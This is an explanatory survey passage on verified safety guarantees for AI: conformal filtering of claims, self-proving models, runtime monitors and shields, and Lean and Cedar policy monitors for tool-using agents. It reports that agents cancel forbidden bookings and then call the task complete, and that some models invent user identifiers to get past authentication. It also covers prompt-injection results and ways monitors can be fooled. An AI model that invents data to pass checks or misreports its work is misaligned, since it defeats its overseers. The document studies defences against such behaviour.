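Deleting claims one at a time can remove a claim that a later step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The earlier method deleted the second calculation but kept the step "setting these equal". The paper's method therefore requires each remaining claim to be deducible from the question, accepted background knowledge and the remaining claims before it.

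The method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph of which claims depend on which. Deleting a claim also deletes everything that depends on it, and calibration uses the sets of claims that remain. The 90 percent guarantee covers the whole remaining argument, so there is no need to add up the errors of its steps. In the tests, about 90 percent of the filtered arguments met the stricter standard, and the filtering kept close to 80 percent of the original claims.

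The lower limit on reliability still holds when the graph is bad, as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) also notes in a later proof. A bad graph leads to more faulty arguments among the labelled examples, and these make the threshold stricter. This correction works only if the labels are right. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a kind of label that takes less work to produce but assumes the graph is correct, and a guarantee based on those labels depends on the same assumption. The filtered arguments are also often incomplete. At the 90 percent target, only 64 percent of the error-free ones contained a correct final answer.

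*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the graph by keeping only the steps before the first suspicious one. In one problem, James has 90 cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 new cards. The model correctly worked out the original total and the number of water cards left, but then gave the new total as 104 instead of 96. The method kept the first two steps, and another attempt from there reached the right answer. The guarantee limits the probability that the retained steps contain a labelled error, regardless of how errors within a chain depend on each other. With a 5 percent limit, the method kept 82 percent of the steps on a set of school mathematics problems. Accepting or rejecting whole chains kept 78 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

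### Labels, changing conditions and selection

All these conformal guarantees are for correctness as judged by the labeller. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, but others use a language model to save time. If 8 percent of filtered answers contain an error that the labeller misses, a 90 percent guarantee ensures only that 82 percent are actually correct. A labeller's accuracy can also depend on whose work it judges. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that OpenAI's older model o3 was 92 percent accurate on proofs written by Gemini and 81 percent accurate on its own.

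Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when new answers differ from the labelled ones. They calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model. Reliability fell below the target, especially in mathematics and when the target was high. Reliability also dropped sharply as they replaced more of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored reliability, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

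Someone who chooses the questions can break the guarantee without changing the model. If the filter fails on 10 percent of questions, a person who finds those questions and asks only them will get a wrong answer every time. The guarantee can also break without bad intent when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence score, because this selection favours false claims that score well. Calibration remains valid only if the labelled examples went through the same selection. If an attacker keeps adapting, there may be no stable set of examples to calibrate on.

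### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, remove the effect of selection on wrong acceptances by placing the probability elsewhere. They train a model to convince a verifier, which is an ordinary program that may ask the model questions and toss coins before accepting or rejecting an answer. The verifier has soundness error s if

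for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The probability here comes from the randomness in the exchange, not from the choice of question. For example, to check whether a matrix C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a verifier can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, each test exposes it with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that C passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million. This holds even if A and B are chosen maliciously, provided the prover commits to C before the verifier picks r.

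A model is β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a stated source, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. The verifier rejects a wrong answer to any question with probability at least 1 − s, so the model is correct on questions from that source with probability at least β − s. The model's success probability is an average over questions, so it may fail every time on unusual ones, but the verifier's guarantee still holds for them. As with deterministic certificates, protection against wrong answers comes from the verifier rather than the model, but here the verifier has a small known chance of error.

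Amit and colleagues demonstrated the idea by training a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results. For example, the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 is a short proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which equals 6. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

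Such a guarantee limits the harm from repeated attempts. If s is one in a million and a model makes 1,000 attempts to pass off wrong answers as correct, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most one in a thousand, a limit that learned judges don't provide.

The method requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a program with a proven soundness error. Where these are missing, a person often has to act as the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this case and allows for the person to make mistakes. Earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds of questioning. Independence is doubtful if the same misleading argument can persuade the same person in every round.

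## Safety proofs for systems that act

When a reasoning system's output is an action, rejecting a bad output is not always enough. A moving car, for example, keeps moving while its software decides what to do next. Engineers therefore prove a fallback action safe in advance, and the system takes it whenever a learned controller's proposal fails the check. The agent of Fallenstein and Soares has a similar design, but in the systems described here, people finish the proof beforehand and the running system only has to test an inequality.

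### A car that must be able to stop

A car drives at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres away. Every ε seconds, a neural network chooses an acceleration of at most A. Full braking slows the car by b metres per second every second. The car is safe if d never falls below 0.

That property is not inductive. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second still satisfies d ≥ 0, but no action can save it. Under full braking the car travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so we use a stronger invariant:

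d ≥ v²/(2b)

The monitor has to make sure that the car can still stop after the network's next choice. In the worst case, the network accelerates at A for the whole interval. The car then travels vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. The monitor therefore tests whether

d ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

If this holds, the car carries out whatever acceleration between −b and A the network chose. Otherwise, the monitor applies full braking.

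Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1. The right-hand side is then about 42.8 metres, so the monitor leaves the network in control when the car is 45 metres from the obstacle but brakes when it is 42 metres away. The car needs 40 metres to stop at its current speed, but if it accelerated for another tenth of a second from 42 metres, it would be 39.99 metres from the obstacle and need 40.8 metres to stop.

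The safety proof is an induction over the decisions. The invariant holds at the start because we only switch the system on if it does. It still holds after the monitor accepts the network's choice, because the test uses the worst-case acceleration and any other choice leaves more room. It also holds when the monitor brakes, because each metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre. Therefore d ≥ v²/(2b) ≥ 0 at all times.

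The proof doesn't depend on how the network makes its choices. A network with random weights would drive badly but would not hit the obstacle, and developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. The network still determines whether the car makes progress, which the proof doesn't guarantee because a car that never moves is also safe.

The proof holds only if the obstacle stays still, the sensors are right and the brakes work as assumed. On ice, where b might be 2, a car at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop. Our monitor would start braking about 43 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at roughly 15 metres per second.

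### Monitors generated from proofs

Working out such inequalities by hand invites mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive them automatically from a proof that a model of the system is safe. In their example, a controller sets the flow f into a water tank with level x and maximum level m. The model is safe if the controller always chooses

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

For instance, with room for half a litre and one second until the next decision, the inflow can be at most half a litre per second.

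ModelPlex also compares the sensor readings with the model. If the level rises after the controller has chosen zero flow, perhaps because a valve is stuck, the safety proof no longer applies and the monitor starts a fallback. The fallback is guaranteed to work only if the real system's deviation from the model stays within a known limit. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only that the system will try to reduce the danger as early as possible.

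*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the guarantee to machine code. Its robot drives slowly enough that the proof can treat stopping as instantaneous. The robot may drive at any speed up to V if its distance d from the obstacle is at least εV, where ε is the longest time between control decisions. Otherwise it must stop. The monitor also rejects any output that changes the distance reading, since a controller could otherwise pass the test by increasing d. To handle rounding, the program computes an interval certain to contain each exact value. Because stopping is always allowed, the robot can stop whenever the interval leaves the result in doubt.

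VeriPhy compiles the monitor with CakeML, the verified compiler also used for Candle. VeriPhy's guarantee still depends on the correctness of the cores of two proof assistants and an arithmetic solver, and on the assumption that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied ModelPlex monitors to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The monitors are also useful during training, because a learner that explores at random will try dangerous actions.

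### Shields

A shield is a similar monitor that a program computes from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. If the model has finitely many states, the program first removes every state that violates the specification. It then removes every state in which all available actions could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, and the shield permits only such actions. For the car, this procedure would remove "one metre away at 20 metres per second" without anyone needing to think of the stopping-distance formula.

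*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shielding for specifications in temporal logic, which can express conditions over several steps, such as "never choose the same action three times in a row". If the learner proposes a forbidden action, the shield can substitute a permitted one. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a right turn as an example of a substitute. The shield can be built without knowing how the learning algorithm works, and in most of the 2017 experiments it also improved learning.

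The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. When the permitted actions depend on the state, the shield cannot determine which actions to allow without such a model.

### Policies for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are programs that book flights, issue refunds or send messages. Companies often state their rules only in the agent's instructions. In the customer-service tests described in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the rules forbid, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable reservation, receive no error message and report that the task is complete.

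In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a monitor between the agent and its tools and wrote the policy in Lean. The monitor allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, it meets every requirement, and all the necessary data is available. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as the customer confirming this exact exchange. The monitor takes these facts from the company's database and its own log, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

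A Lean proof shows that the monitor allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. Lean checks this proof when developers build the policy, so individual calls don't need their own proofs. The guarantee assumes that the monitor receives accurate data and that every relevant call goes through it.

The experiments used five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion weights. The customer-service tasks came from τ²-bench, and the attacks, which try to make the agent follow malicious instructions, came from DTap.

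| Measure | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran and changed data | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed, refusals unexplained | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed, refusals explained | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero follows from the theorem, so the other rows are more informative. When the monitor named the broken rule and gave a hint, the remaining performance loss on τ²-bench was only 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Explanations also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents less often repeated a call that the monitor had just refused.

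The loss on DTap came mostly from a policy that let agents read data but not change it. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, agents completed about 75 percent of ordinary tasks with or without the monitor, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent with it. The low attack rates elsewhere are less impressive because the policy also blocked most of the useful work there.

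Some refused calls need only a small correction. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70 more, Lean can suggest 40 instead and prove that the policy allows it. In recorded sessions, 252 refusals were due to the values in a call, and Lean found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues have not yet given these corrections to a running agent.

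### Rules extracted from written policies

Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the Lean rules and then corrected them by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates more of this work. In the paper, a language model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. NOMOS checks for such defects with an ordinary program that compares each rule with the tool descriptions. Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline survived.

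The resulting monitor has no soundness theorem, but it worked well on the airline tasks. The share of the agent's data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 234 of 353 without the monitor to 3 of 116 with it. The agent also completed tasks more consistently with the monitor. In retail, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls to 40 of 582. The monitor applies its rules mechanically, so the extracted rules presumably did not describe the remaining 40 cases correctly.

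In a banking test, a correct rule still blocked useful work. The rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The monitor refused the payment because the account number appeared only in that file, and the rule could not distinguish a number in a genuine bill from one planted by an attacker. The rule also let the agent divert a payment to someone the user had paid before, which happened in 8 of 288 attack tests.

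Monitoring can also slow agents down without helping them finish tasks safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two small open models and found that enforcement lengthened conversations and used more computing power. The models often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication step. A monitor can catch this only if it compares the identifier with a reliable record.

### Cedar

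Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is a deployed example of a policy checker with formal proofs. Its policies state who may do what to which resource. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does, so it denies any request to which no policy applies.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the developers wrote Cedar twice. One version is a readable model of 1,673 lines in Lean, with 5,714 lines of proofs. The other is the production code, 15,693 lines of Rust. The proofs establish seven properties of the Lean model, including these:

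- A request is denied if any forbid policy applies.
- The order of the policies does not affect the decision.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
- Every function terminates.

No proof connects the Lean model with the Rust code. The developers instead use differential testing, which gives both versions the same random requests and policies and reports any disagreement. AWS engineer Pant (2026) said in the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that about 100 million of these tests run every night. AWS requires this comparison before releasing a new version.

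The two methods found different mistakes. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including an endless loop that random testing had missed because so few inputs trigger it. Differential tests and related random tests found another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. The tests also missed some bugs, including one in the Rust code for "in", the operator that policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. The developers fixed it, but a bug like this could give someone the wrong permissions even though every theorem about the Lean model remains true.

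In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced a service that checks AI agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. Customers can write a policy in ordinary English, which a language model translates into Cedar. A solver then checks for suspicious results, such as a policy that can never allow anything, and can also compare two versions of a policy. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a policy grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The solver reports that this stricter-looking change makes the policy more permissive, since an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. *SymCert* describes proofs that five such analyses in an AWS service are correct.

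Neither the proofs nor the solver can show whether a policy matches what its author meant. When *AutoCedar* (2026) added feedback from Cedar's own checking tools to a language model's drafts, the share of policies equivalent to the reference policy rose from 66 to 89 percent of 200 cases. The other 11 percent would still wrongly allow or deny some requests.

The facts a policy uses can also be wrong. One of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but reads that date from the agent's own tool call. An agent that gives a false date would pass the check unless the refund tool looks up the real one. AWS's discount policy takes the customer's status from a more reliable source, a login token that the language model cannot change.

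### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to powerful AI systems. In their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the car example, the world model is the set of equations for speed and braking, the specification is d ≥ 0, and the verifier is whatever checks the induction proof. For more complicated systems, the guarantee could use several world models.

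Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. "The car does not reach the obstacle" is precise, but "the system does no harm" has no agreed formal definition. A specification could limit how much an AI system raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes are harmful and what "doing nothing" means for a system that already runs, for example, a power grid. Even an ordinary company policy can be ambiguous. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3 percent of an agent's data-changing calls broke the airline policy under a strict reading of its confirmation clause, compared with 36.8 percent under a more permissive reading.

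Another objection is that models of the physical world are always incomplete. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions. Selection makes matters worse, as it does for conformal methods. A planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to favour plans whose results the model overestimates, even if the model's predictions are good on average.

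Proofs also don't cover what the model leaves out. Our car's model contains no other vehicles, so hard braking counts as safe even if the car behind cannot stop. The Lean policies cover tool calls but not what agents write to customers. In the customer-service and travel tests where the harm was in the reply, attacks succeeded 30.2 percent of the time with the monitor, compared with 41.0 percent without it.

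### Narrow domains and conservative models

Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues say the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. The braking monitor doesn't have to model why people drive, and a monitor for refunds needs only the company's records and rules. In such narrow domains, people can also agree on a specification without settling what "harm" means in general.

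They also recommend conservative models, which include every behaviour that might occur, even if this makes the system more cautious than necessary. If braking can range from 2 to 8 metres per second squared, we can put b = 2 into the inequality. The guarantee then covers icy roads too, but the monitor takes over at about 104 metres instead of 43, even in good weather.

Another reply is that systems can detect when their models are wrong, as ModelPlex does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model, simplify it into one that a verifier can analyse, and measure the error the simplification introduces. This is a research plan, though it draws on existing methods for measuring such errors.

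These replies work when the designers know what can vary and by how much, but they don't help with something nobody thought to include. Suppose we add pedestrians to the car's model and, to be conservative, allow one to step out anywhere at any time. The only provably safe action is then to stay still. To let the car move, we have to rule out some possibilities, and only evidence about real pedestrians can justify that. A proof is therefore useful in practice only if its model covers what can really happen and still rules out enough for the system to do its job. Such models often exist for braking and tool permissions. Nobody has one for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its advice.

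### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple led it at first. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing electricity grids.

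In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million developing specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs.

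ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but let the first round, which includes work on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to its scheduled end. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, again gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access to a general chatbot. ARIA had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives as another reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

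The applications now focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Further funding is open to teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs, and ARIA plans to have a separate team attack each verified system. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

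Software is an easier place to start, because the world model can consist largely of the program and the processor it runs on. Success with software would not answer the objections about physical systems, but Ammann still hopes to extend the work to them as the tools mature. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is developing ways for people to audit them. The programme also funds research on how the people affected by a system can decide which risks are acceptable. It is due to end in late 2027.
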